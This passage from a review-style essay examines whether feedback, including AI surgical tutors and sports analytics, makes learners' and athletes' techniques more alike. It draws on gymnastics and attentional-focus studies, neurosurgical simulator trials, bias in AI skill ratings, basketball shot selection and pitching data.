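Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-controlled and low-frequency KP feedback enhances gymnastics skill learning*, studied 232 students who were learning a vault in which the gymnast runs up, puts both hands on the apparatus and jumps over it with legs apart. The feedback was a slow-motion replay with two spoken corrections from an instructor. It was available after every attempt or after two in every ten, and either the instructor or the student decided when to use it. After 30 attempts and a 48-hour break, the students vaulted without feedback. Two judges scored their form out of ten from video, without knowing which group each student had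 been in.

| When feedback was available | Who decided | Score at the end of practice | Score 48 hours later | Standard deviation of the later scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every attempt | Instructor | 7.14 | 7.15 | 0.45 |
| After every attempt | Student | 7.30 | 7.43 | 0.57 |
| Two attempts in ten | Instructor | 7.26 | 7.34 | 0.51 |
| Two attempts in ten | Student | 7.50 | 8.32 | 0.42 |

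The clearest comparison is between the two groups whose instructor controlled the feedback. The group that received feedback on only a fifth of attempts later scored 0.2 points higher, or about 0.4 standard deviations. This is a useful result from an unusually large experiment, but it only partly fits the guidance hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts that these students would be behind at the end of practice, but the students were already slightly ahead.

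The high score of the last group is harder to explain. Yang and colleagues attribute the benefits of choice and less frequent feedback to motivation and to students' monitoring of their own learning, but their measures of the two had a correlation of 0.965, so the two are almost impossible to separate in this experiment. The paper lists only 116 requests for feedback from the 116 students who could choose. If that count is complete, each student asked about once in 30 attempts on average, and the group with unlimited feedback hardly used it.

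The judges scored the vaults against a fixed list of criteria, including take-off angle and body alignment. A higher average therefore means students came closer to a standard technique. The spread of scores in the last column cannot show whether the students' techniques became more alike, because two students can lose a point for different faults.

Two other experiments measured part of the movement itself. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, 27 people practised a complex task for two days and took a test without feedback on the third. The feedback during practice was about when they began to apply force. One group received it on every attempt, one on half of its attempts, and one never. In the test, the more feedback a group had received, the later in the movement it applied force, so the change in technique lasted at least until the day after practice.

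*Reducing Knowledge of Results about Relative versus Absolute Timing*, by contrast, suggests that less frequent feedback can help. The researchers taught people movements that shared a rhythm but differed in overall speed. People who got feedback about the rhythm on half of their attempts later reproduced it better than people who got that feedback on every attempt. Together, the two experiments suggest that learners can keep a change in how they move, but they don't settle how often a coach should give feedback on it.

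### Attention to the wheels or the feet

Comments about the body may also affect learning by changing what people think about. People have an internal focus when they attend to their moving body, such as their arms in a golf swing, and an external focus when they attend to the movement's effect, such as the path of the club or the ball.

Gabriele Wulf and her colleagues started this line of research in 1998 with a ski simulator, whose platform the learner moves from side to side. They told some learners to concentrate on their feet and others on the wheels directly under their feet. The learners who concentrated on the wheels learned the task better. In a second experiment, people on a balance platform did better when they thought about markers in front of their feet than about the feet themselves.

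Wulf later explained such results with the constrained action hypothesis. It holds that consciously trying to control the limbs interferes with the fast, automatic processes that would otherwise coordinate the movement, whereas thinking about the movement's effect does not. If the hypothesis is right, a coach who tells someone to bend the elbow to 90 degrees may disrupt the movement even when 90 degrees is the correct angle.

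Chua, Jimenez-Diaz and colleagues (2021) pooled the published experiments in *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning*. In 73 studies with 1,824 participants, people performed 0.26 standard deviations better with an external focus than with an internal one. In the studies of learning, the advantage on retention tests was 0.58 standard deviations. Chua and colleagues found no sign that the advantage of an external focus depended on age, health or skill.

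Even if these figures are correct, they do not show that an internal focus is worse than no instruction. Chua and colleagues note that in most studies that included a group given no instruction about attention, that group did about as well as people with an internal focus. Many people may think about their bodies anyway. If so, a comment about the elbow wouldn't make the learner worse than no comment would, but it would be a missed opportunity to direct their attention elsewhere.

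### How much of the benefit is reporting bias?

Brad McKay, who also led the large analysis of feedback frequency, analyzed the same experiments on attention and reached a very different conclusion. In *Reporting bias, not external Focus* (McKay, Corson and colleagues, 2024), he and his colleagues tried to allow for unpublished results.

If an external focus had no effect, about one in forty experiments with 20 people in each group would still find a significant advantage for it by chance. In groups this small, only a large difference is significant, so these chance advantages would average about three-quarters of a standard deviation. If journals published only those experiments, readers would see a strong effect that does not exist. With 80 people in each group, the significant chance advantages would average a little over a third of a standard deviation. So when small studies report larger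 effects than big ones, other small studies may have gone unpublished.

McKay and colleagues fitted 36 statistical models to the data Chua and colleagues had collected. Some models use the way reported effects change with a study's precision to estimate what a very precise study would find. Others estimate how much less likely disappointing results are to be published, and give extra weight to the disappointing results that were published. The final figure is an average of all the models, weighted towards those that fit the data better.

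| Measure | Advantage of an external focus in Chua and colleagues | After correction by McKay and colleagues | Plausible range after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate performance | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.17 |
| Retention test | 0.58 | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.74 |
| Transfer test | 0.58 | 0.09 | −0.21 to 0.62 |
| Efficiency of muscle activity | 0.83 | 0.06 | −0.35 to 0.69 |

Chua and colleagues had considered reporting bias. They discarded every result that significantly favoured an external focus, and the average of the remaining results still favoured an external focus. They concluded that no amount of missing research could reduce the effect to zero.

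McKay and colleagues reply that this test works only if publication depends solely on significance. Researchers may also be more willing to publish a result that just misses significance than one that favours an internal focus. The published non-significant results would then also lean towards an external focus, and averaging them would not remove the bias. The best-fitting models did include influences of this kind.

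This is strong evidence against a general benefit for immediate performance, but much weaker evidence against one for retention, which matters more to someone who wants to train without the coach. For retention, the range after correction still includes the original estimate of 0.58, and the data favour no effect over some effect by only 1.3 to 1. McKay and colleagues accept that their models may have corrected too much.

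The results also vary widely between studies. If the true effects on retention are normally distributed with the mean and spread that McKay and colleagues estimate, an internal focus would be better in about 41% of situations. Some of the variation may come from flaws in the studies or from participants who ignored the instruction about what to focus on. Researchers have no validated way to check what participants were thinking about.

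Later research has not settled the dispute. *The farther, the better?* (Zang, Guo and Wang, 2025) pooled 20 trials with 497 people and found that they performed 0.59 standard deviations better when they focused on something distant, such as the target, than when they focused on their bodies. This is an average of published trials, so missing studies could have inflated it in the same way. Novices' performance did not differ significantly between focusing on something distant and focusing on something close, such as the golf club.

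### What each kind of comment leaves open

Researchers who compare external and internal focus are not comparing free and prescribed technique, although the two distinctions overlap. These comments to a tennis player show how the distinctions differ.

| Comment | Where it directs attention | What the player can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| "The ball landed a metre too long." | The ball | Any technique that shortens the shot |
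| "Clear the net by a metre." | The ball | Any technique that gives the ball that height |
| "Keep the racket on the path shown on the screen." | The racket | Only how the joints move the racket along the path |
| "Bend your elbow to 90 degrees." | The body | Everything except the angle of the elbow |

The comment about the racket encourages an external focus but specifies more of the movement than the comment about the elbow. An AI coach could therefore stop mentioning the body and still push everyone towards the same stroke. Similarly, the ICEMS instruction to reduce the distance between the instruments directs attention to the tools but still tells the surgeon how to hold them.

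Knowledge of results leaves learners the most freedom, but they may not use that freedom. A player who hears only that the ball was long may copy the player on the next court. Some tasks also allow little variation in technique. Schmidt and Shapiro's students could move the slide only along its track, so different ways of holding the body would not have shown up in the results.

Very few of these experiments could have detected narrowing. Marschall and colleagues list several that measured consistency, but that usually means how much each person's own attempts vary. In Schmidt and Shapiro's test two days after practice, each student's times varied by 21 to 24 milliseconds around their own average, with no significant difference between the groups. Their averages did get closer to one second in the groups that had waited longer for feedback, so those students must have become more alike in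 their timing. But one second was the target they were given, and they could have hit it with different arm movements. The experiment on the timing of force comes closer to measuring technique, but it reports only a change in the average.

If the guidance hypothesis is correct, constant correction makes people's technique more alike mainly while the correction lasts, and an AI coach that spoke less often would change their technique more permanently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among-person variance in squat depth starts at 50. A coach that comments on every repetition reduces it to 18 during practice, but it returns to 45 a month after people stop using the coach. A coach that comments on every fifth repetition reduces it only to 30, but it stays there. A researcher who filmed only the practice sessions would conclude that the first coach narrowed technique more, and would miss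 the second coach's larger lasting effect.

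## What happened when AI tutors taught surgical hand skills?

Surgery is also a manual craft, and trainees have long learned it by apprenticeship, which surgeons sum up as "see one, do one, teach one". Researchers have run randomised trials of AI tutors in surgery, though not in pottery, assigning some learners to an AI tutor and others to a human teacher or to practice alone.

Surgical educators also want learners to become more alike in skill. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) note that wide variation in surgeons' skill is linked to worse results for patients, and they hope AI can "reduce skill heterogeneity". Reducing differences in skill need not narrow technique, since two surgeons can operate equally safely in different ways. But a tutor that compares learners' movements with experts' may reduce differences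 in both skill and technique.

### Removing a simulated tumour

Most of the trials come from the McGill laboratory that built ICEMS and use the same two exercises on the NeuroVR simulator. In both, students remove a tumour from beneath the pia, a thin membrane that covers the brain. They lift the pia with forceps in the non-dominant hand and suck out the tumour with an aspirator in the other. They try to remove the whole tumour with as little bleeding and damage to healthy brain as possible.

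The practice exercise lasts up to five minutes and shows a yellow tumour in white tissue. The realistic one lasts up to 13 minutes and shows an off-white tumour in pink tissue. Students do the realistic exercise once, without feedback, so it works as a transfer test. But they do it right after practising, and none of the McGill trials brought students back on a later day.

Of the 70 medical students in the 2022 trial, 23 learned from an AI tutor called the Virtual Operative Assistant, which gives feedback after each attempt. Another 24 learned from senior trainee surgeons who watched their screens remotely, and 23 practised without feedback. After five attempts, the AI-taught students averaged 0.14 on the ICEMS expertise score, which runs from −1 to 1. The human-taught students averaged −0.62, and those who practised without feedback averaged −0.56. In the realistic exercise, the AI-taught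 students still scored 0.53 higher than the human-taught ones.

Experts who rated videos of the realistic exercise, without knowing who had taught whom, saw much smaller differences between the groups. On a seven-point scale, they gave the AI-taught students 4.63 on average, the human-taught students 4.40 and the untaught students 3.86. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The two scoring methods favoured different teachers. The AI tutor taught four of the 16 measures used for the ICEMS score, while the human instructors taught the six qualities listed on the experts' rating form. But the AI-taught students also improved on eight ICEMS measures that their tutor never mentioned, so they had not simply practised for the test.

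### Four measures out of 270

*AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the recordings of the AI-taught and untaught students to see what else had changed. Of 270 measures that differed between neurosurgeons and novices, the tutor taught the four that an algorithm had picked as most closely associated with expertise: the rate of bleeding, the greatest force of the forceps, the acceleration of the hand holding them, and the distance between the two instrument tips. Students had to reach expert level on bleeding and force before the tutor moved on to acceleration and distance.

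The researchers set aside 90 measures of how students sucked up blood, because the amount of bleeding varied too much, and tested the other 180. Between the first and fifth attempts, the AI-taught students changed significantly on 62 of the 180. The untaught students also changed on ten of those 62, leaving 52 on which only the AI-taught students changed.

That count is imprecise. Fazlollahi and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, and 180 tests at the usual 5% threshold would give about nine significant results even if nothing had changed. Chance may therefore explain several of the 62 changes, but it cannot explain them all. Many of the measures also overlap, such as a hand's speed during the whole exercise and during tumour removal. And a change that is significant in only one group may be nearly as large in the other.

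Direct comparisons between the groups after the fifth attempt are more reliable. The table gives each difference as a percentage of the neurosurgeons' average on that measure. The expert range covers values within one standard deviation of that average.

| Measure | How much lower it was in AI-taught than in untaught students | AI-taught students compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of removing healthy tissue | 76% | Reached the expert range |
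| Greatest divergence of the instruments | 97% | Reached the expert range |
| Greatest change in the force of the forceps | 46% | Fell below the expert range |
| Speed of the dominant hand | 48% | Moved further below the expert range |
| Acceleration of the dominant hand | 35% | Moved further below the expert range |
| Rate of removing tumour | 32% | Stayed below the expert range, further than untaught students |

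The AI-taught students damaged much less healthy tissue, although none of their lessons was about healthy tissue. They also moved the aspirator more slowly and removed less tumour in the same time. With practice, the untaught students removed tumour faster and damaged more healthy tissue.

This tutor's four lessons all taught students to be careful: cause less bleeding, press less, accelerate less and keep the instruments together. None rewarded speed or the amount of tumour removed. The students shifted towards what the tutor taught, and their forceps became steadier than the experts'. People who worry that AI coaching favours speed and economy might have expected the opposite, and a tutor that taught students to clear the tumour quickly might well have made them faster and rougher.

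The algorithm may have left out speed because of how it chose its measures. If neurosurgeons are both steady and quick, steadiness alone can be enough to distinguish them from novices, and adding speed barely improves the classification. Surgeons who have practised for years have both qualities, but students who learned steadiness in one session did not also become quick. Teaching only the measures that identify experts can therefore leave out other skills that experts have.

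The reason the dominant hand slowed down is less obvious, since the lesson on acceleration was only about the other hand. Fazlollahi and colleagues suggest that training one hand changed how the brain controlled both. A simpler explanation may be that the tutor also told students to keep the instruments close together, so slowing one hand would have slowed the other.

Yet the experts who watched the realistic exercise rated the AI-taught students' economy of movement 1.35 points higher than the untaught students'. The speed measurements come from a different exercise, the last practice attempt. The experts may also have meant something else by economy. A surgeon who moves slowly but without wasted movement can look economical to a person, but would get a low efficiency score from a program that divides the amount of tumour removed by the time taken.

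Working slowly and safely may be a sensible way for a novice to start. The study ended too soon to show whether these students would have sped up later or kept a cautious habit that no neurosurgeon in the sample had.

### Corrections during the operation

ICEMS gives spoken corrections while the student is operating, whenever performance strays too far from the level it predicts for an expert. Yilmaz and colleagues tested it with 97 students in a trial published in 2024. One group heard its corrections and afterwards watched clips of their errors. Another had a senior trainee surgeon beside them, who could explain strategy or take over the instruments to demonstrate. The third group saw only their scores after each attempt.

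On the fifth practice attempt, students with the AI tutor scored 0.33 higher than those with a human teacher. But the AI tutor was still correcting its students then, and the guidance hypothesis predicts that some of this advantage would disappear once the corrections stopped. In the realistic exercise, without feedback, the AI-taught students averaged −0.23, the human-taught students −0.26, and the students who had seen only their scores −0.34. These differences were not significant.

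Students taught by human teachers pressed harder with the forceps on their second attempt than on their first. The software caught this, but the teachers had little information about how hard anyone was pressing, so they could not easily correct it. An AI tutor that measures force can teach a part of technique that a person watching the screen would overlook.

Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that a student using ICEMS may handle the instruments correctly without removing enough of the tumour, because the system assesses handling more than the progress of the operation. The Virtual Operative Assistant had the same limitation, and its students removed tumour slowly.

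### The same errors in a teacher's own words

A later trial kept error detection the same and varied how errors were explained to students. Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, split 87 students into three groups and used ICEMS to detect errors in all of them. In one group, the AI tutor spoke the corrections. In another, a trainee surgeon read out the tutor's exact words when a coloured indicator appeared on a screen. In the third, a trainee surgeon saw the same indicators but explained the correction in their own words.

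Davidovic and colleagues counted the corrections in the four practice attempts with feedback. The table combines their counts with Giglio and colleagues' scores.

| Who gave the corrections | Total corrections | Corrections per student, first attempt with feedback | Corrections per student, last attempt with feedback | Average score in the realistic exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | 1,464 | 12.8 | 12.6 | −0.35 |
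| Human, in the tutor's words | 1,183 | 10.2 | 8.3 | −0.32 |
| Human, in their own words | 728 | 8.5 | 4.6 | −0.14 |

In the realistic exercise, students whose teacher used their own words scored 0.20 higher (before rounding) than those with the AI tutor and 0.18 higher than those whose teacher read from the script. These differences are modest on a scale from −1 to 1, and all three averages were on the novice side of zero.

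The AI-taught students heard almost as many corrections in their last attempt with feedback as in their first. This may be because the tutor often told them what to improve without telling them how. One of its instructions was "Careful control of bleeding will improve your performance", which is little help to someone who doesn't know how to control bleeding. A human teacher could watch the student and suggest a remedy. Neither paper reports what the teacher said, though the researchers are analysing the recordings.

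Several facts limit what this result shows. Only one person taught in their own words, so that person's students may have benefited from an unusually good teacher. All the students were near the start of medical school, and each attended one 90-minute session. The three groups' overall scores did not differ significantly on the sixth practice attempt, which the students made without feedback. Giglio and colleagues suggest that the students were tired, and point out that those with the personal teacher still had lower risks of bleeding and injury than the AI-taught students. Of the five measures of technical performance that Davidovic and colleagues analysed in the realistic exercise, only the force of the aspirator differed significantly. It was lower with the personal teacher than with the AI tutor.

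The trial also offers evidence on whether a human teacher protects learners from a narrow standard. The teacher could choose the words but gave feedback only when ICEMS detected an error, so the software still determined what counted as wrong. This teacher's students made the fewest errors by that standard. A good human teacher may therefore bring learners closer to an AI coach's reference than the AI coach can alone. A teacher who could overrule the software when an unusual movement worked would be a different case, which none of the groups tested.

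### Pooling the trials

Two reviews from 2026 combine these trials with others. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies with 268 participants. Experts rated students who had learned with AI 0.20 points higher on a seven-point scale, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.39. Only three of the studies had these ratings, and leaving out any one of them makes the difference statistically non-significant.

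About 80% of the weight in that average comes from *An expert-led and artificial intelligence system-assisted tutoring course* (Yang and Shulruf, 2019), a small study of suturing in Taipei. The medical interns chose between the regular training, an extra course with an expert, and an extra course with an expert and an AI system, so keener interns may have picked the fullest course. The interns who used the AI system also had an expert teaching them, so the study cannot show that an AI tutor can replace one.

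Hanna and colleagues found no significant difference in ICEMS scores. The 2022 trial strongly favoured AI, and the average difference falls to zero without it. The human instructors in that trial taught remotely and only between attempts, which may have put them at a disadvantage compared with teachers in the later trials.

In *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues (2026) included three trials with 281 students and found no significant difference in technical performance between AI and human instruction either. In one trial, Sun and colleagues compared 41 students taught by a different AI tutor with 41 taught by a human. Experts rated the AI-taught students 3.90 on average and the human-taught students 4.20. For Giglio and colleagues' trial, Shah and colleagues used the students whose teachers read out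 the AI tutor's words as the human-taught group, which is hardly a fair test of human teaching.

The two reviews share much of their evidence, so they do not count as independent confirmation. Their results are consistent with AI tutors being slightly better than human teachers, slightly worse or about as good.

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators, but Hanna and colleagues also describe a randomised trial in China with 18 surgeons learning to remove gallbladders from real patients. Software analysed videos of their operations and wrote reports, which coaches used in 30-minute sessions. The coached surgeons improved more than others who studied on their own. The comparison does not separate the benefit of the software from that of having a coach.

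### Whose technique sets the standard?

Hanna and colleagues point out that AI tutors "operationalize expert standards rather than transcend them". In the McGill trials, those standards come from a small group of people.

The 14 neurosurgeons who set the expert range in the 2023 study were all right-handed men from McGill. Developers also used data from these surgeons to train ICEMS. Of the 46 students, 27 were women, and two of the 23 AI-taught students were left-handed.

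None of the trials tested whether women or left-handed surgeons remove tumours differently, so the make-up of the sample does not show that the standard is wrong for anyone. Handedness may matter less than it seems, because the simulator's measures are for the dominant and non-dominant hand rather than the right and left. But if some good surgeons do work differently because of their hands, strength or training, the software has little chance of learning this from the sample.

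Even a random sample of 14 surgeons would often miss a minority technique. If one surgeon in ten uses it, there is about a 23% chance (0.9^14) that none of the 14 does. The risk is greater if the sample comes from a single university.

The surgeons also differed in how often they were likely to perform this operation. Five of the 14 specialised in the spine, and only four in tumours and epilepsy, where surgeons use this technique most often. They had been staff surgeons for between one and 25 years. Fazlollahi and colleagues reply that neurosurgeons master the technique during their training, and that models built on this sample can estimate how far trainees have progressed. This is good evidence that the standard reflects experience, but it doesn't show that every departure from the standard is a fault.

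### When software misjudges good surgeons

An AI system that rates surgeons can make more mistakes about some groups than others. In *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills*, Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) studied SAIS, which uses video to rate two skills, handling a needle and driving it through tissue, as high or low. They used recordings of robotic prostate operations from the University of Southern California (USC), Houston Methodist Hospital and St. Antonius Hospital in Germany.

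The researchers checked how often SAIS's low ratings were correct. At Houston, 57% of its low ratings for needle driving were correct for surgeons who had done 100 or fewer robotic operations, compared with 80% for surgeons who had done more. At USC the pattern was reversed, with 85% correct for the less experienced surgeons and 75% for the more experienced.

The software's accuracy also varied with the patient's anatomy. In ratings of needle handling at Houston, 73% of low ratings were correct when the prostate was 49 millilitres or smaller, and 88% when it was larger. Surgeons often have little say in which patients they operate on, so a good surgeon could get a low rating because of the patient.

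Gaps like these are hard to interpret because if one group performs well more often than another, more of its low ratings will be wrong, even if the software is equally likely to misjudge any good performance. Kiyasseh and colleagues retrained SAIS on equal numbers of good and poor performances by surgeons with more and less experience. A gap remained, so an unbalanced training set probably isn't the whole explanation.

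The researchers also tried SAIS on medical students practising on a surgical robot. In needle handling, it wrongly marked down men more often than women. AI ratings therefore don't always favour men, and people may not be able to predict the direction of a bias without testing for it.

A partial remedy was to train SAIS to also identify the moments in each video that mattered for the rating, as marked by human experts. For needle driving at USC, this raised the share of correct low ratings by 32% for the worst-affected group. Gains were often much smaller at the other hospitals, and some results at Houston got worse. Two other remedies reduced wrong low ratings but increased wrong high ones.

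SAIS also highlights the parts of a video that support its rating, which surgeons could use as feedback. A companion paper, *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, examines whether these highlights are equally reliable for all groups of surgeons. A surgeon misled by a highlight may change a technique that was already working. If a coach misleads one group more often, that group will be under more pressure to move like the others.

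### Did the students become more alike?

None of the McGill trials reports how much the students' techniques differed from one another, so none tests narrowing directly. The 2022 trial does give a 95% confidence interval for each group's average score, which allows a rough estimate of how much the students' scores differed, because the interval's width depends on the number of students and the standard deviation of their scores. For the AI-taught students after five attempts, the interval extends about 0.135 on either side of the average. Multiplying this by the square root of 23 and dividing by 2.07 gives a standard deviation of about 0.31.

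| Group | Standard deviation of ICEMS scores, first attempt | Standard deviation of ICEMS scores, fifth attempt | Standard deviation of expert ratings, realistic exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.3 |
| Remote instructor | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| No feedback | 0.22 | 0.21 | 1.0 |

The AI-taught students' scores seem to have spread out rather than converged, possibly because the students moved through the lessons at different speeds. All 23 met the standard for bleeding and force, but only 14 also met the standard for acceleration and distance by the end.

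The increase may also be due to chance. Although the researchers had assigned students at random, the group with remote instructors had a much smaller spread than the others on the first attempt, before any teaching. Their own check found no significant difference in variances. In Yilmaz and colleagues' trial, the same calculation for the realistic exercise gives a standard deviation of about 0.27 with the AI tutor and 0.30 in each of the other two groups, a negligible difference.

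Other research suggests that trainees' scores may converge. *Status of the application of artificial intelligence (AI) in robotic surgical skills*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which AI feedback on needle handling and driving helped trainees who had started out performing worse. If weaker trainees improve and stronger ones do not, their scores will become more alike.

But, as with the gymnastics students' marks, the spread of scores is a poor guide to how much technique varies, because scores can spread out even while every student learns to hold the instruments the same distance apart.

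Researchers could use the simulator's recordings to test whether AI tutoring narrowed students' technique, for example by comparing how much the distance between the instruments varied within the AI-taught, human-taught and untaught groups. Yilmaz and colleagues offer their data on request, as do Davidovic and colleagues. The analysis would have to start from the original recordings, because Yilmaz and colleagues replaced extreme values with the nearest ordinary ones and Giglio and colleagues removed them. Some of those values may have come from students with an unusual technique.

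Even then, a single trial would probably be too small to detect a difference in variance. With 23 students in each group and normally distributed measurements, one group's variance would have to be about 2.4 times the other's for the difference to be statistically significant. If practice alone left a variance of 32 and an AI tutor reduced it to 18, a trial would need about 95 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2022 trial had fewer students than that in all three groups combined.

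## Have data analysis and machine feedback made expert players more alike?

The surgical trials were too small to show whether technique narrows. Professional sport has much larger records, because teams have used data analysis for many years and cameras now track every player in the top leagues. But most of the evidence that players have grown more alike concerns tactics (what a player decides to do) rather than technique (how the player does it). In basketball, shooting from long range is a tactic, and the way the player moves the elbow and wrist is technique. A league can adopt one tactic while its players carry it out in different ways.

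### Why basketball teams take so many threes

In the National Basketball Association (NBA), a basket scores three points from behind a painted line and two from inside it. As Terhanian explains, a shot's expected value is its points multiplied by the share of such shots that go in. Suppose a player makes 40% of shots from just inside the line, for 0.80 points per attempt. If stepping back behind the line lowers the player's accuracy to 36%, each attempt is worth 1.08 points, or 35% more. A two-point shot has to go in 54% of the time to match that, which is realistic near the basket but not from further out.

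The sum is simple, but teams took decades to act on it. The NBA's board approved the three-point line in 1979, by 15 votes to 7, according to The Ringer's *Missed 3s Are Taking Over the NBA* (2025). In 2016, threes still made up just 28% of shots. Their share rose to 38% over the next four years, which The Ringer (2024) attributes to the dominance of the Golden State Warriors and the growing influence of analytics. It reached 39% in 2024, and the Washington Examiner (2024) gives 42% for the first weeks of the 2024–25 season. For the whole of 2025–26, the share calculated from StatMuse figures is about 44% for both the Cleveland Cavaliers and the Chicago Bulls, who took more threes than most teams.

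Average shot choice has moved a long way in one direction, but these figures don't show whether the differences between teams have shrunk. Some of those differences are large. Front Office Sports reports that the Boston Celtics were taking 51.2 threes a game in 2024–25, seven more than any other team. The Denver Nuggets won the 2023 title after ranking 24th of the 30 teams in three-point attempts, although they ranked fourth in accuracy.

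Threes may also have lost their scoring advantage over twos. Paine shows in *NBA Teams Might Genuinely Be Taking Too Many 3-Pointers Now* that the value of the average three has stayed fairly steady for nearly two decades, while the average two has caught up with it. StatMuse's figures for 2025–26 fit this. The Cavaliers scored about 1.08 points per three-point attempt and 1.15 per two-point attempt, and the Bulls scored 1.07 and 1.11. These figures leave out free throws, which add to the advantage of twos because defenders foul players near the basket much more often. In the season Paine looked at, teams got about 16.4 free throws a game from two-point attempts and 1.1 from threes. At a success rate of 78%, those free throws add roughly 13 points a game from twos and one from threes.

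Shane Sanders and Justin Ehrlich of Syracuse University, who appeared in a WBUR (2025) programme on whether basketball teams take too many threes, included fouls and free throws when they compared the value of shots. They found that the average three-point shot had been worth less than the average two-point shot since the 2017–18 season.

This suggests that teams now overuse the three, but it doesn't quite prove it. A team that gave up its worst threes would have to take more twos, and those might be difficult shots that its players currently turn down, rather than average ones. Threes may also make twos easier, since defenders who guard the line leave more space near the basket. Scoring has not collapsed, either. Early in the 2025–26 season, The Ringer (2025) reported that the league was on pace for its highest offensive efficiency ever.

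If two-point shots keep gaining value, some teams should be able to score more by taking more of them, so competition could bring back some variety. These calculations use only where a player shot from and whether the ball went in, so they don't measure technique.

### How pitchers design a pitch

Baseball pitching bears more directly on technique, because a small change in the hand or arm alters the ball's flight. In baseball, "stuff" means a pitch's speed, spin and movement. Air deflects a spinning ball, so backspin makes a fastball drop less than it would without spin, and other kinds of spin carry the ball sideways.

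To design a pitch, a pitcher throws in front of a tracking device that measures the ball's speed, spin and movement, while a high-speed camera films the fingers at release. The pitcher then changes the grip or the angle of the hand, throws again and compares the two sets of numbers. The tracking numbers are knowledge of results, and the video is nearer to knowledge of performance. Teams can increasingly examine the rest of the body. Major League Baseball (MLB) has spent about five years installing biomechanics cameras in every stadium and in most minor-league ones, according to Birmingham Medical News' *Major League Baseball Releases Pitcher Injuries Report*.

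In December 2024, MLB published a study of pitcher injuries based on interviews with more than 200 people, including former pitchers, surgeons, coaches and team officials. *MLB releases report on injuries to pitchers* (2024) describes broad agreement that the causes were pitchers trying to throw faster, designing pitches with more extreme movement, and using maximum effort in both training and games. Throwing harder increases the twisting force on the elbow. Pitchers spent 13,666 days on the injured list in 2005 and 32,257 in 2024, according to theScore's *MLB pitching-injury study knows the causes, but solutions may be elusive*.

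Interviews can't establish a cause, and Glenn Fleisig, a biomechanics researcher who advises MLB on injuries, acknowledged that "the survey does not prove what the issues are". The timing of the injuries also doesn't fit a simple link with speed. In Sports Illustrated's *MLB Internal Report Suggests New Pitching Rules to Curtail Injuries*, Tom Verducci writes that injuries between the start of spring training and Opening Day rose by 82% from 2017 to 2024. Injuries during the season rose by only 17%, and had fallen in each of the last three years even though pitchers were throwing faster than ever. Some of the experts blamed winter training, when pitchers try to add speed and redesign their pitches.

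Whatever the exact cause of the injuries, pitching is a strong example of athletes training towards what is easy to measure. One college coach told MLB that young pitchers' recruitment profiles are all "velocity, spin rate, vertical break", with the runs they allow listed last. At one showcase for top high-school players, an average of 5.6 pitchers a year reached 95 miles per hour (mph) between 2014 and 2019, compared with 36 in 2024. Goodhart's law applies only in part, because fast pitches are harder to hit and speed is still a good sign of an effective pitcher. The harm is to pitchers' durability, which a radar gun doesn't measure.

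Pitch speeds have not fallen since the study. MLB has since restricted off-season scouting of amateurs to discourage year-round training, according to Fox Sports' *Flamethrowers rule mound as right-hander average 4-seam fastball reaches 95 mph*. But by July 2026, the four-seam fastball, the standard fast pitch, averaged 94.7 mph, up from 94.5 in 2025 and 91.9 in 2008, according to the Associated Press' *Fastball velocity up to 94.7 mph in MLB* (2026). That would be a record for the sixth season in a row.

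### Have pitchers' deliveries become more alike?

Individual pitchers now vary their fastball speed less. MLB's study found that the standard deviation of four-seam fastball speed fell from 1.18 mph in 2017 to 1.09 in 2024. Verducci takes this as a sign that pitchers, who used to save their hardest throws for important moments, now hold back less.

*The hidden reason why velocity levels keep rising* (2026) compares each pitcher's fastest and slowest fastballs in a season. The average gap was 7.37 mph in 2008, 4.92 in 2025 and 3.47 partway through 2026. It narrowed because the average slowest fastball gained 5.1 mph between 2008 and 2026, while the average fastest gained only 1.2.

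The last drop, to 3.47, is probably exaggerated because the 2026 season was still under way and pitchers had thrown fewer fastballs than they would by its end. The more pitches someone throws, the more likely it is that one will be unusually fast or slow. If a pitcher's speeds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.1 mph, the gap between the fastest and slowest averages about 5.5 mph over 100 pitches and 7.1 mph over 1,000. The standard deviation doesn't have this problem, and it fell by a modest 8% in seven years. Both figures measure how much each pitcher's own speed varies, so they don't show whether pitchers' techniques have become more alike.

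Pitchers have also added new types of pitch. More of them threw at least five types in 2025 than in any other year since the league's current tracking system started in 2015. Tracking devices and slow-motion video make a new pitch easier to learn, so machine feedback has increased the variety of pitches each player throws. It may still have reduced the differences between players. If one pitcher throws a four-seamer and a curveball, another throws a sinker and a slider, and each learns the other's two pitches, both become more versatile, but they now throw the same four pitches.

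The arm angle at release is a direct measure of technique. Baseball Savant, MLB's statistics site, has published it for every pitcher since 2020. An arm level with the shoulder is at 0 degrees, and one straight overhead is at 90. *How baseball's unorthodox pitchers found their way* (2026) profiles several pitchers at the low end. Tyler Rogers of Toronto releases the ball close to the ground, at −61 degrees. His 83.2 mph fastball is the slowest in the league, but he has tied for second among relief pitchers in value over the last six seasons. Justin Lawrence throws at 95.5 mph from 3 degrees, which almost nobody else does.

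These pitchers benefit from being unusual. "If I threw over the top, I probably wouldn't be playing," said Ryan Thompson of Arizona, whose arm angle is −13 degrees. Batters rarely see pitches from that angle, so part of the advantage would disappear if everyone copied him. Nothing comparable protects unusual technique in squats or tumour operations, where there is no opponent. Thompson also studies data on how his own pitches move, since ordinary drills may not suit his delivery. These data help him improve the delivery he has, unlike a comparison with an average arm angle.

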